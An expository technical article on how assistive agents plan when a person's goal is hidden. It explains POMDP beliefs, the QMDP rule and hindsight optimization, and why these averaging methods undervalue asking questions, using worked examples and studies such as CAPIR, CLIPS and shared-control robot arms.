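# Approximate planners for assistants that do not know the person's goal, and why they undervalue asking

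## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

Assistance with a hidden goal is a decision problem in which a machine, the assistant, must help a person without knowing what they want. A kitchen robot watches someone take oats from the shelf and cannot tell whether they are making porridge or a parfait. A desktop program watches someone click through folders and does not know which file they want. The assistant can act on its best guess, hold back or ask. A wrong guess creates extra work, holding back leaves the person to do everything alone, and asking interrupts them.

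Decision theory can specify exactly what the assistant should do, but computing this takes too long for all but small tasks, so builders use approximate planners. The QMDP rule and hindsight optimization both score an action by averaging over the goals the person might have. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) simulates possible futures, including what the assistant would learn in each. The averaging methods need much less computation, but they undervalue any action whose only benefit is information, such as asking a question.

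### Decisions when everything is visible

The standard model of acting step by step in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the gain or loss from that action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that matters for predicting what comes next. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. If a task has no fixed end, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

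A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For example, suppose a person is in a long row of rooms with food two doors to the east, and opening a door and walking through it gives a reward of −1. Going east has a Q-value of −2. Going west has a Q-value of −4, because it gives a reward of −1 and leaves the person three doors from the food. Someone who has the Q-values needs no further planning and takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

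Planning over a limited number of steps in an MDP is also efficient in the technical sense. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) places it in the class P, the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of their description.

### Belief, and the human model that changes it

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot fully observe the state. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) defines a POMDP as the four components of an MDP plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation. After every step the decision-maker receives one observation, which may fit several states. Earlier observations also contain evidence about the state, so the current one alone is a poor basis for action. The full record of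 actions and observations, called the history, contains all the evidence but grows with every step.

The decision-maker can summarize the history without loss as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. It uses Bayes' rule to compute each new belief from the previous one, the latest action and the latest observation. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new observation under that possibility, then rescales the results to sum to one.

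For an assistant the unseen part of the state is the goal, and the observations that matter are the person's own actions. Turning an action into evidence takes a human model, an assumed probability π(a | s, g) that a person with goal g in state s would take action a. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, update the belief after each action of the person by

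new P(g) = (1/Z) · old P(g) · π(a | s, g)

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Goals under which the action was likely gain weight, and the others lose it.

To set the probabilities in the human model, Fern and colleagues begin by assuming that people act nearly optimally. They express this with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(K · Q(a, s, g)), where Q(a, s, g) is the person's Q-value for action a in state s with goal g when no assistant is present. The constant K sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At K = 0 the person chooses at random, and as K grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best action.

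In the row of rooms, food lies two doors east of the person and wood two doors west. The assistant's belief is 0.3 for food and 0.7 for wood, and the person goes east. If the goal is food, going east has a Q-value of −2 and going west −4, so with K = 1 the probability of going east is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88. If the goal is wood, the Q-values swap and the probability of going east is about 0.12. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 for food and 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 for wood. Their sum, 0.348, is Z, and the new belief in food is 0.264 / 0.348, or about 0.76, so food is now the more likely goal.

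That result depends heavily on K. With K = 0 the step east tells the assistant nothing and the belief in food stays at 0.3, while with K = 3 it jumps to 0.99. If K is too high, the assistant will treat a person's slip as near proof of their goal, and if K is too low, it will keep doubting after the person has made the goal plain. Fern and colleagues therefore use the Boltzmann model only as a starting point, weighted as a chosen number of imaginary past actions, and add the person's real actions to the count. If someone always takes the same one of two equally short routes, the model will gradually come to expect that route.

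### The hidden-goal MDP

In most POMDPs, the agent is uncertain about much of the world. Fern and colleagues defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which the assistant sees the whole world and all of the person's actions, and is uncertain only about the person's goal. Each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and a goal drawn at random from a finite list. The person and the assistant then take turns until one of them brings about a goal state or time runs out. The assistant can normally choose a "noop", which does nothing and passes the turn. Both parties' actions contribute to a single total reward, measured from the person's point of view.

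In this model the person is part of the environment. They follow a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant plans around it. Once the goal is known, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which each transition covers the assistant's action and the person's reply. A hidden-goal MDP is thus a set of ordinary MDPs over the same visible states, one for each goal. The episode takes place in one of them, but the assistant does not know which. Each MDP has its own Q-values, written Q_g(s, a), which measure how good action a would be in state s if the person were known to want g. The QMDP rule starts from these values.

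Machine learning researchers have studied the same structure under several names. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies the case where one of several MDPs is drawn at random at the start of an episode and stays fixed but hidden until the end. It lists hidden-model MDPs, contextual MDPs and concurrent MDPs among the earlier names for this case.

Fern and colleagues describe several of their assumptions as simplifications: the person and the assistant take strict turns, the person's next action depends only on the current state and the goal, and the world is fully visible. Two other assumptions are harder to drop. The designer has to list the possible goals in advance, because the assistant never observes a goal directly and so has no obvious way to learn the list. The goal also has to stay the same for the whole episode. In early informal studies some users changed their goals halfway through,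 and after that the researchers assigned the goals themselves.

The hidden goal can be a set of reward parameters rather than a place or an object. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use parameters θ that determine how much the person values each outcome. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person sees θ. This is a two-player game because the person may also choose actions to influence the assistant. Once the designer fixes a model of how the person acts, the game becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, a result that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). In this POMDP, θ serves as the goal because it is constant and hidden from the assistant, and the person's actions give evidence about it.

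An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows what the conversion assumes. A person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two of one kind or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a general liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better overall by making one of each, even though this gives up 0.02 at the start.

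The same action supports different beliefs under different human models. If the robot assumes the person is ignoring it, one of each means that θ is exactly 0.5. If it assumes the person is teaching, one of each means that θ could be anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.55. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that a change in belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the observed action, because the policy sets the probability of that action under each possible θ. Fixing the human model simplifies planning, but any error in the model carries over into every later belief.

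### Why exact planning is out of reach

Fern and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a hidden-goal MDP is as hard to solve as a general POMDP, even though the assistant sees the world and the only unknown, the person's goal, never changes. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. Nobody has a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

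The proof turns a known PSPACE-complete problem, the truth of a quantified Boolean formula, into a task for an assistant. Such a formula says that for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ such that for every value of x₃, and so on, all the clauses in a list come out true. Each clause is a set of conditions of which at least one has to hold. In the task:

1. Each clause is a possible goal, and the person draws one at random and keeps it secret.
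2. The person sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin.
3. The assistant sets each "there is" variable on its turn, having seen the earlier tosses.
4. When every variable has a value, the reward is 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 if it is false.

The assistant learns nothing useful about the secret clause until the end. So to be sure of the reward, it has to make every clause true however the coins fall, which it can do if and only if the formula is true.

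Suppose a formula has the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", the person sets x₁ by a coin flip, and the assistant then sets x₂. The assistant gives x₂ the opposite value to x₁, so both clauses hold and the expected reward is 1. Now change the clauses to "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂". If x₁ is true, both clauses hold. If x₁ is false, one clause is false whatever the assistant does, and half the time it is the secret one. The expected reward is at most 0.75. An efficient method for finding the best assistant could therefore be used to decide efficiently whether any such formula is true.

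The person's random choices make the problem harder. When all transitions and observations in a POMDP are certain, Bovy and colleagues classify planning over a limited number of steps as NP-complete, an easier class in which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. In a hidden-goal MDP, the person's choices can be random even if the world is deterministic, so the planner still faces the kind of randomness found in an ordinary POMDP. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) cites a proof by Steimle and colleagues (2021) that computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, when one of several known MDPs is in force and the planner cannot tell which. Bovy and colleagues show that POMDPs remain PSPACE-hard even when every state has some chance of revealing itself at each step, because it may never do so.

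Fern and colleagues call the tasks in their proof "quite pathological", so the proof may be a poor guide to ordinary tasks. Real people usually show what they want through their behavior, early enough for the information to be useful. The theorem rules out a method that is both exact and fast on every task. It does not rule out fast methods that do well on the tasks people actually have, or finding out which tasks those are.

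The number of possible plans still grows quickly in ordinary cases. An assistant that expects to learn something needs a tree rather than a fixed list of actions, with a first action and then a separate continuation for every observation that might follow. With 3 actions and 2 possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans. A two-step plan picks one of the 3 actions and then one of the 3 one-step plans for each observation, which makes 3 × 3² = 27. Three steps give 2,187 plans, four give 14,348,907, and five give more than 600 trillion. In general, as Pineau and colleagues explain, the number of plans to compare after adding a step can be as large as the number of actions times the previous number of plans raised to the power of the number of observations.

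They also give the calculation that an exact planner has to carry out. The value of a belief b with t steps to go is

V_t(b) = max over a of [ Σ R(s, a) · b(s) + γ · Σ P(z | a, b) · V_{t−1}(b after a and z) ]

where the first sum runs over states s and the second over observations z. Every action leads to several possible new beliefs, and the planner has to work out the best course from each of them before it can score the action.

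Pineau and colleagues name two difficulties. The "curse of dimensionality" is that beliefs form a continuous space with nearly as many dimensions as there are states, so a planner cannot go through them one by one. The "curse of history" is the growth in plans just counted. Discarding plans that are never the best choice helps a good deal, and in practice the number often grows exponentially with the horizon, compared with doubly exponentially in the worst case. Updating the belief is easier than planning. Their 2011 paper describes robots that track beliefs over a million states in real time, whereas computing the best policy exactly appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states. An assistant can therefore usually compute how uncertain it is, but it has to approximate the choice of action.

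### How an assistant learns the goal

Sometimes the assistant becomes more certain of the person's goal just by watching each step the person takes. Fern and colleagues expect this to be common, since a person with a goal tends to act towards it, and they base their methods that need less computation on that expectation.

However, evidence that the assistant gets without asking can come late. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot help cook one of 30 dishes, many of which start the same way. They trained a neural network on simulated cooking sequences to guess the dish, and it was right for about 84% of held-out sequences. They attributed its errors to steps that several recipes share. By the time a distinctive ingredient appears, the robot may have spent half the meal helping with the wrong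 thing or not helping at all.

Unlike free watching, waiting requires the assistant to give up a chance to do something useful. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues first published the model in a 2006 conference paper, also called *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In that version, when the assistant passes its turn, the person acts, and the assistant's cost for passing is the expected cost of the person's action. If the assistant could have spared the person that step, the person has done unnecessary work and the assistant has gained one observation.

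Asking a question is purely an information-gathering action, because it helps with the task only through the answer. Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments and suggested that a small amount of look-ahead would handle them. Ghose and colleagues point out that questions add to the person's burden, can interrupt a conversation or another task, and are hard for some people to answer aloud. An answer may also leave part of the goal unknown. For example, someone who says they want oatmeal has not said whether to make it with milk or water, or what to put on top.

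An assistant can also act so that the person's next move gives evidence about their goal. Ghose and colleagues look for critical decision points, states where people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, they take the predicted distribution over the person's next action under each goal, measure how much each pair of distributions differs, and add up the differences. A state counts as a decision point if its total passes a threshold.

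In one kitchen scene, the person might be making salad or stew, and the ingredients for both are the same so far. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients, which helps with either dish. Adding ingredients to the pan or the bowl would help with one dish and spoil the other. The person is then left with the kale in hand and a choice between pan and bowl. The planner weighs how much progress an action makes against how much the next state will reveal about the person's goal, so the robot does not seek information for its own sake. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes the same trade-off for hidden reward parameters, where a robot uses its influence on the person to learn about those parameters while still pursuing reward under its current estimate.

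Provoking a reply in this way depends more on the human model than watching the person does. The robot has to predict what the person would do, under each possible goal, in a state that has not yet occurred. If the prediction is wrong, the robot can steer the task towards a state where the person's action reveals nothing about their goal.

### Two mugs

A problem with two mugs is small enough to work by hand, and it has most of these choices in it. A person wants either mug A or mug B. The assistant's belief is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and since the two have to sum to one, a single number describes it. Everything else is in plain view. The assistant has four actions:

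| Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch mug A | +10 if the person wants A, −10 if they want B | The task ends |
| Fetch mug B | +10 if the person wants B, −10 if they want A | The task ends |
| Ask | −1 | The person names the mug, and the belief goes to 0 or 1 |
| Wait | −0.5 | The task goes on, and anything the person does meanwhile changes the belief through the human model |

The total is the sum of the rewards, with no discount. The assistant may ask or wait before it fetches, but each time it asks or waits reduces the total.

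## Scoring each action by its average over the possible goals

If the assistant knew which mug the person wanted, it would fetch that mug. Under the QMDP rule, the assistant calculates how good each action would be if it knew the goal, for every possible goal. It then averages each action's values, weighting each goal by how likely it believes that goal to be. The name refers to the Q-values of the MDPs in which the goal is known.

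Part of the work can happen before the assistant meets the person:

1. For each goal g, solve the MDP in which the person wants g and the assistant knows it.
2. Store the resulting Q-values, Q_g(s, a), for every state and action.

The assistant then repeats three steps at every turn:

3. Update the belief with the person's latest action.
4. Score each available action by its average, Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a), where the sum runs over the goals.
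5. Take the action with the highest score, or the lowest if the Q-values are costs.

Value iteration is a standard method for the first step. It starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly updates each one using the action with the best combination of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, until the values barely change. The person's replies are part of each MDP, so the human model affects the Q-values as well as the belief.

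When the assistant updates its belief about the person's goal, it should count only the person's actions as evidence. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, warn about a robot that infers the goal from motion it helped produce. The robot pushes toward the goal it already favors, treats the resulting motion as evidence for that goal, and grows more confident for no good reason. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe a similar mistake. If an assistant that has not yet acted treats its own inaction as part of the person's plan, it may conclude that the person wants something that needs no help.

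The rule predates its use in assistants. Later work credits it to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), which looked for practical ways to solve POMDPs in general. At the time, existing techniques could not find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. The paper tested several simple methods, which all came close to the best possible result on extremely small problems. None of them could solve a slightly larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation, but a combination of two new approaches did well on it. The rule averages over every possible hidden state in a general POMDP, but only over the possible goals in a hidden-goal MDP.

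### A move that is best for neither goal

Suppose a robot hand has to reach object A or object B, which lie ahead of it on opposite sides. It can first turn toward A, turn toward B or move straight forward. For each first move, the table gives the expected total cost if the assistant knew the goal from then on, and the average cost under two beliefs about the goal.

| First move | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B | Average at 50/50 | Average at 80/20 for A |
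|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward A | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Toward B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the two goals are equally likely, the assistant moves forward, although it would never do so if it knew the goal. Turning to the correct side scores 1 better than moving forward, but turning to the wrong side scores 3 worse, so turning is worse on average.

If p is the probability that the person wants A, the average cost of turning toward A is 4p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 4p. This is below 5, the cost of moving forward, when p is above 0.75. By symmetry, the assistant turns toward B when p is below 0.25, and it moves forward when p is between the two. The costs therefore determine how confident the assistant must be before it commits to one object. If the cost of moving forward were 5.5, the threshold for turning toward A would be 0.625.

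Whether a single move can help with both goals depends on where the hand is. Javdani and colleagues illustrate this with two starting positions. In the first, the hand is directly between the two objects, so moving toward one means moving away from the other, and the robot gives no help until one goal becomes more likely. In the second, moving forward brings the hand closer to both objects, so the robot can help even when the two goals are equally likely.

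### Voting, and acting on the most likely goal

A voting rule can also combine the known-goal solutions. It weights each goal's best action by the goal's probability and chooses the action with the largest total. A simpler assistant picks the most likely goal and acts as if it were certain. Predict-then-act methods do the same, but only help once that goal's probability passes a threshold.

With the robot hand, neither of these rules ever selects moving forward, because it is not the best move for any goal. At p = 0.6, both select turning toward A, which has an average cost of 5.6, compared with 5 for moving forward.

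With more than two goals, voting and acting on the most likely goal can give different answers. Suppose there are three goals with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Going left costs 4, 4 and 20 under the three goals, and going right costs 5, 5 and 4. Left wins the vote with 0.6, but its average cost is 10.4, against 4.6 for right. Voting fails here because it ignores how much better one action is than the other under each goal. An assistant that acted on the most likely goal, the third, would correctly go right. If the 20 were a 5, the average for left would drop to 4.4, making left the better choice, but that assistant would still go right.

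Averaging requires the numbers for different goals to be on the same scale, while voting and acting on the most likely goal use only the ranking of actions within each goal. If a designer measured the time to reach A in seconds and the time to reach B in quarter-seconds, every number in the B column would be four times as large. At 50/50 the averages would be 18 for turning toward A, 12 for turning toward B and 12.5 for moving forward. The assistant would turn toward B, although nothing about the person or the objects had changed. This problem is easy to spot with seconds, but harder when the goals are different meals or documents and the designer has made up the rewards by hand.

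### Why the average is optimistic

An exact planner looks for a single policy that does as well as possible across all the goals. The policy can respond to what the person does, but it cannot depend directly on the goal. With V_g^π(s) as the expected total reward of policy π when the goal is g, the best achievable value is

V*(b) = max over π of [ Σ b(g) · V_g^π(s) ]

If we swap the maximum and the average, we get

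Σ b(g) · [ max over π of V_g^π(s) ]

In the second expression, the assistant can use a different policy for each goal, which would require knowing the goal. Under each goal, the policy chosen for that goal does at least as well as any single policy used for all goals. The average over goals is therefore at least V*(b). For costs, the maximum becomes a minimum and the inequality reverses, so the second expression is at most the true cost.

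The QMDP score makes the same swap one step later. After an action a, the assistant sees the person's response z, arrives in a new state s_z and has a new belief b_z. The exact value of a is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of V*(b_z) over the possible responses. Replacing each V*(b_z) with its optimistic version, Σ b_z(g) · V_g(s_z), where V_g is the value under the best policy for goal g, can only raise the total. Bayes' rule then simplifies it, because

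P(z | b, a) · b_z(g) = b(g) · P(z | g, a)

The new beliefs differ from the old one, but weighted by their probabilities they average back to it. The result is Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a), the score in step 4. The rule thus values an action as though the assistant will know the goal as soon as it has taken that action. For rewards, this gives

V*(b) ≤ max over a of Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a) ≤ Σ b(g) · max over a of Q_g(s, a)

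The expression on the right is the value if the assistant learns the goal before acting, and the middle one is the value if it learns the goal just after. The robot-hand example uses costs, so the inequalities reverse. At 50/50 odds between the goals, the average cost is 4 if the assistant learns the goal before moving and 5 if it learns it after the first move, so the true cost is at least 5.

The actual cost of moving forward depends on when the person shows the goal. Suppose moving forward costs 1 and brings the hand to a fork, where turning the right way costs 4 in total and turning the wrong way costs 8, because the person corrects the assistant at once and it has to turn back. If the person shows the goal before the fork, moving forward costs 5 in total. If the person gives no sign until the assistant turns, moving forward costs 1 plus an average of 6, or 7 in total, and turning immediately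 would have been better, at an average cost of 6. If the person shows the goal in time with probability q, moving forward costs 7 − 2q on average, so it is the better choice only when q is above one half. The QMDP score is 5 whatever q is.

Sometimes the bound is enough to show that the rule has chosen correctly. When p is 0.9, turning toward A costs 4.4 on average, and the assistant can achieve that figure with a person who corrects mistakes at once. Moving forward costs at least 5 and turning toward B at least 7.6, however much the person reveals, so turning toward A is the best move. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, describes this use of bounds to rule out poor actions. He also cautions that heuristic approximations have no guaranteed precision, although one can often tell whether they overestimate or underestimate.

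Poupart's lecture slides *POMDP Bounds* (2013) list the fast informed bound next to QMDP as an upper bound on value. To compute it, a planner chooses the best next action for each possible observation, whereas QMDP chooses one for each possible hidden state. This makes the bound tighter in most POMDPs. It makes no difference in a hidden-goal MDP, where each observation fits exactly one next state for a given current state and goal, so choosing by observation is the same as choosing by next state. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) introduces bounds that are provably tighter than the fast informed bound. They take longer to compute, but Krale and colleagues found that they still speed up leading POMDP solvers on a wide range of benchmarks.

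### Hindsight optimization

Javdani and colleagues treat "QMDP" and "hindsight optimization" as two names for the same approximation. They trace the second name to Chong and colleagues (2000) and Yoon and colleagues (2008), who use it more broadly for a method that samples the outcomes of all future chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each sampled future, and averages the results. In a hidden-goal problem, this method makes each plan with the goal and every later chance outcome already given, including the random part of the person's behavior.

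This extra knowledge can change the decision even when the goal is known. Suppose the person has asked for a mug from the next room. The robot can take a long corridor at a cost of 5, or it can walk up to a pair of doors at a cost of 1 and then go through one of them. After the robot picks a door, one of the two is chosen at random to stick. Going through the robot's chosen door adds a cost of 2 if it is free and 10 if it is stuck.

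The doors have an average cost of 7, which is 1 plus an average of 6. Value iteration gives that figure, so under the QMDP rule the robot takes the corridor, at a cost of 5. A hindsight planner samples a future in which, say, the left door sticks, and finds the plan that uses the right door, at a cost of 3. Every other sample also gives 3, so the planner sends the robot to the doors, even though their average cost is 7.

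QMDP picks the best plan separately for each possible goal and then averages the results. Hindsight optimization also picks a separate plan for each way the chance events could turn out. Each of these steps can only make the estimate more optimistic, so for rewards the hindsight score of an action is at least as high as its QMDP score, which is at least as high as the true value. The QMDP and hindsight scores are equal if, once the goal is fixed, either nothing is left to chance or a single plan is best however the chance events turn out. Predictable physics alone does not guarantee that they are equal, because the person's replies may still be random.

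In the robot-arm experiments of Javdani and colleagues, the arm's motion is deterministic and the planner computes future costs as if the person will give no further input. The cost calculation therefore involves no randomness, so using both names for one method does no harm.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, describe the relationship differently, saying that the two methods choose actions by the same formula and that the QMDP bound is tighter. The second claim is correct if "tighter" includes "equally tight". The first is false for hindsight optimization in the broader sense, as the two-door example shows. Both claims hold if "hindsight optimization" means only that the assistant learns the goal before its first action instead of just after it. That meaning would give the 4 and the 5 in the robot-hand example.

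They also say that hindsight optimization assumes uncertainty about the state cannot change, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation. An assistant whose belief could never change would have to choose one plan for all the goals. Because it could carry out that plan, the plan's value could not be higher than that of the best policy, whereas hindsight optimization gives a value at least that high. The same problem appears in their own example, where a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and opening the other door earns 100. They give a hindsight value of 100, which is right for a planner that will know where the tiger is. If the belief stayed at 50/50, the best possible value would be 50.

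### What the calculation costs

The rule needs one stored number for each combination of goal, state and action. With 30 goals, 100,000 states and 10 actions, that is 30 million numbers, which a laptop can hold in memory. Each decision then takes 300 multiplications, plus the belief update. Doubling the number of goals doubles the work, both in advance and at each turn. Computing the average doesn't involve the trees of possible plans that make exact planning take so much computation.

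The main difficulty is that the numbers of states and goals can grow very quickly. Each new object multiplies the number of states by the number of places it could be. The number of goals also multiplies when goals have several parts. Ten independent yes-or-no choices about a meal give 1,024 possible goals, and twenty give more than a million. To cope, builders usually split the task into smaller ones or compute Q-values only when they need them.

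*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes a helper for a video game in which a player and a dog hunt ghosts in a maze. Only the player can shoot, so the dog's job is to round up the ghosts. In a maze with 100 positions, a player, a dog and three ghosts have 100⁵, or ten billion, possible arrangements. *CAPIR* treats catching each ghost as a separate subtask involving only the player, the dog and that ghost. Each subtask has a million arrangements, so the three together have three million.

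CAPIR solves each subtask in advance by value iteration. During the game it keeps a belief about which ghost the player is after and chooses the action with the highest belief-weighted average of the subtask Q-values. This is the QMDP formula, though Nguyen and colleagues do not call it that. The player can also change targets, so CAPIR shifts the belief to allow for this before it takes the player's latest move into account. In one illustration, the player stays with the current ghost 80% of the time and switches 20%. With k subtasks, this step adds about k² operations per turn, which is trivial for three ghosts. Switching affects only the belief, because each ghost's Q-values are still computed as if the player will pursue that ghost until catching it, and they leave out the other ghosts.

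Twenty graduate students played five levels twice each, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with a member of the research team controlling it, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated CAPIR's dog as good as or better than the human's more than half the time, and completion times were close. CAPIR did badly on the fourth level because one natural path through the maze could have led to any of the three ghosts. It started out considering the three ghosts equally likely and took several turns to work out the target, while the human expert did so sooner. On the fifth level, which was larger but less ambiguous, games with CAPIR took 4.3% longer on average. The study was small and used students from the researchers' own department or university. It compared the whole system with a skilled person, so it cannot show how much the averaging contributed compared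 with, say, chasing the most likely ghost.

CLIPS, the assistant built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, computes its Q-values as it goes instead of solving the whole task for every goal in advance. The person it helps is trying to reach one of four colored gems behind locked doors, or to do household tasks such as setting a table, and can give spoken instructions. CLIPS assumes that the person has in mind a joint plan for both of them. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say a given sentence under each plan, then combines this estimate with evidence from the person's actions. To score its own actions, it searches for low-cost plans from the current state, then takes the action with the lowest average cost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state that this amounts to the QMDP approximation.

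One of their examples is a counterpart of the forward move. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue and the green gem, and CLIPS unlocks that one.

Across 30 gem problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the instruction gave it 0.55, and one that used only the actions gave it 0.31. The alternatives whose plans Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS. On 25 household problems, the range was 1.30 to 1.48. In the gem problems, CLIPS's choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the average choices of 100 people who saw the same situations.

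These results mostly reflect how well CLIPS infers the goal. The two reduced versions differ from it only in the evidence they use, so the comparison does not test averaging against voting or against acting on the most likely goal. CLIPS also stopped updating its belief after the person's opening actions and instruction, and it then worked with a simulated person. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when the person's later behavior reveals less than the QMDP score assumes. CLIPS also goes through every possible goal, which was practical for these problems, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this breaks down when there are too many possible goals, plans and commands.

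## Hindsight optimization on a shared-control robot arm

The hand of a robot arm can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a joystick usually controls only two of these six movements at once. In modal control, a common scheme, the person steers one pair at a time and presses a button to switch pairs. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, cites a measurement by Herlant and colleagues that switching takes about 17% of the time people spend on a task.

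An assistant could do much of this work if it knew which object the person wanted. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built an assistant that uses the QMDP rule to handle uncertainty about the person's goal. Javdani and colleagues developed the method further in a 2017 paper and reported studies of three tasks, for which they recruited 61 people in all.

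### Blending

The main rival was blending, a predict-then-act method that Dragan and Srinivasa published in 2013. A predictor picks the most likely goal, the robot works out its own command for reaching it, and an arbitration function mixes that command with the person's. The more confident the predictor, the more weight the robot's command gets. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence depends only on distance:

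confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the hand to the nearest pose that would achieve a goal, and D is a cutoff. With D = 20 cm, confidence is 0 at 30 cm and 0.5 at 10 cm. The robot therefore gives no help during the long approach.

Javdani and colleagues also cite a safety problem that Trautman described in 2015. Blending combines two decisions without checking the result, so two good commands can produce a bad one. If the person steers left around a bottle and the robot steers right, the average goes straight into the bottle. Under the QMDP rule, the robot sees the person's command first, then chooses its own action, accounting for where the two together will move the hand.

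### Reading the joystick

The human model comes from maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a method by Ziebart and colleagues for describing people who pursue a goal efficiently but imperfectly. It gives each sequence of inputs a probability that shrinks exponentially with the sequence's cost. For a single input u in state x, the version that Javdani and colleagues use is

π(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

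where V_g(x) is the lowest cost at which the person could reach goal g alone, and Q_g(x, u) is the cost if they give input u first. The difference is the extra cost that the input causes, so the formula works much like the Boltzmann model in Fern and colleagues' work. The exact version replaces the minimum in value iteration with a "soft minimum" over all inputs, which takes too long to compute for continuous motion. Javdani and colleagues follow Dragan and Srinivasa in using the ordinary minimum instead.

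The costs are set by hand. Each step costs a constant α while the hand is farther than a distance δ from the target pose. Within that distance, the cost per step falls linearly to zero at the target. This shape is based on how people move the hand, which is quickly and at a steady rate when far away, then more slowly as they line it up.

Suppose α is 0.5 and two objects lie far away on opposite sides of the hand. A push toward A wastes no steps if the person wants A, but if they want B it wastes two, the push itself and another to undo it. At 0.5 each, those steps add a cost of 1, so the push is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely under A as under B. A belief of 0.5 in A rises to 0.73 after one push and 0.88 after two. If the person leaves the joystick alone, they waste one step under either goal, and the belief does not change.

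Many earlier methods inferred the goal only from the robot hand's starting and current positions, so the robot's own motion counted as evidence. Suppose the belief that the goal is A is 0.6, and the robot moves the hand one step toward A while the person does nothing. Such a method would raise the belief to 0.80, then to 0.92 after another step. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities of the person's inputs, each computed at the state in which the person gave it. In this example, the belief stays at 0.6.

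The safeguard is weaker close to an object. The model assigns a lower cost to staying still near a target than far from it, so it treats a hand hovering near A as evidence for A. This is reasonable when the person has stopped to line up a grasp, but the person's lack of input also counts in favor of A when the robot brought the hand there. With α at 0.5, an idle step at distance δ/2 from A multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 1.28, whoever moved the hand. The formula implies this effect, although Javdani and colleagues do not discuss it.

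### Several grasps for one object

A person who wants a ball usually doesn't mind how the robot hand grips it. Javdani and colleagues call each acceptable pose a target, and in one illustration a ball has 16 of them. For assistance, the cost of reaching the ball is the cost of its lowest-cost target, so if one grasp would cost 3 and another 9, the goal's cost is 3. The minimum is used instead of the average, 6, because the robot can choose the grasp but not the person's goal.

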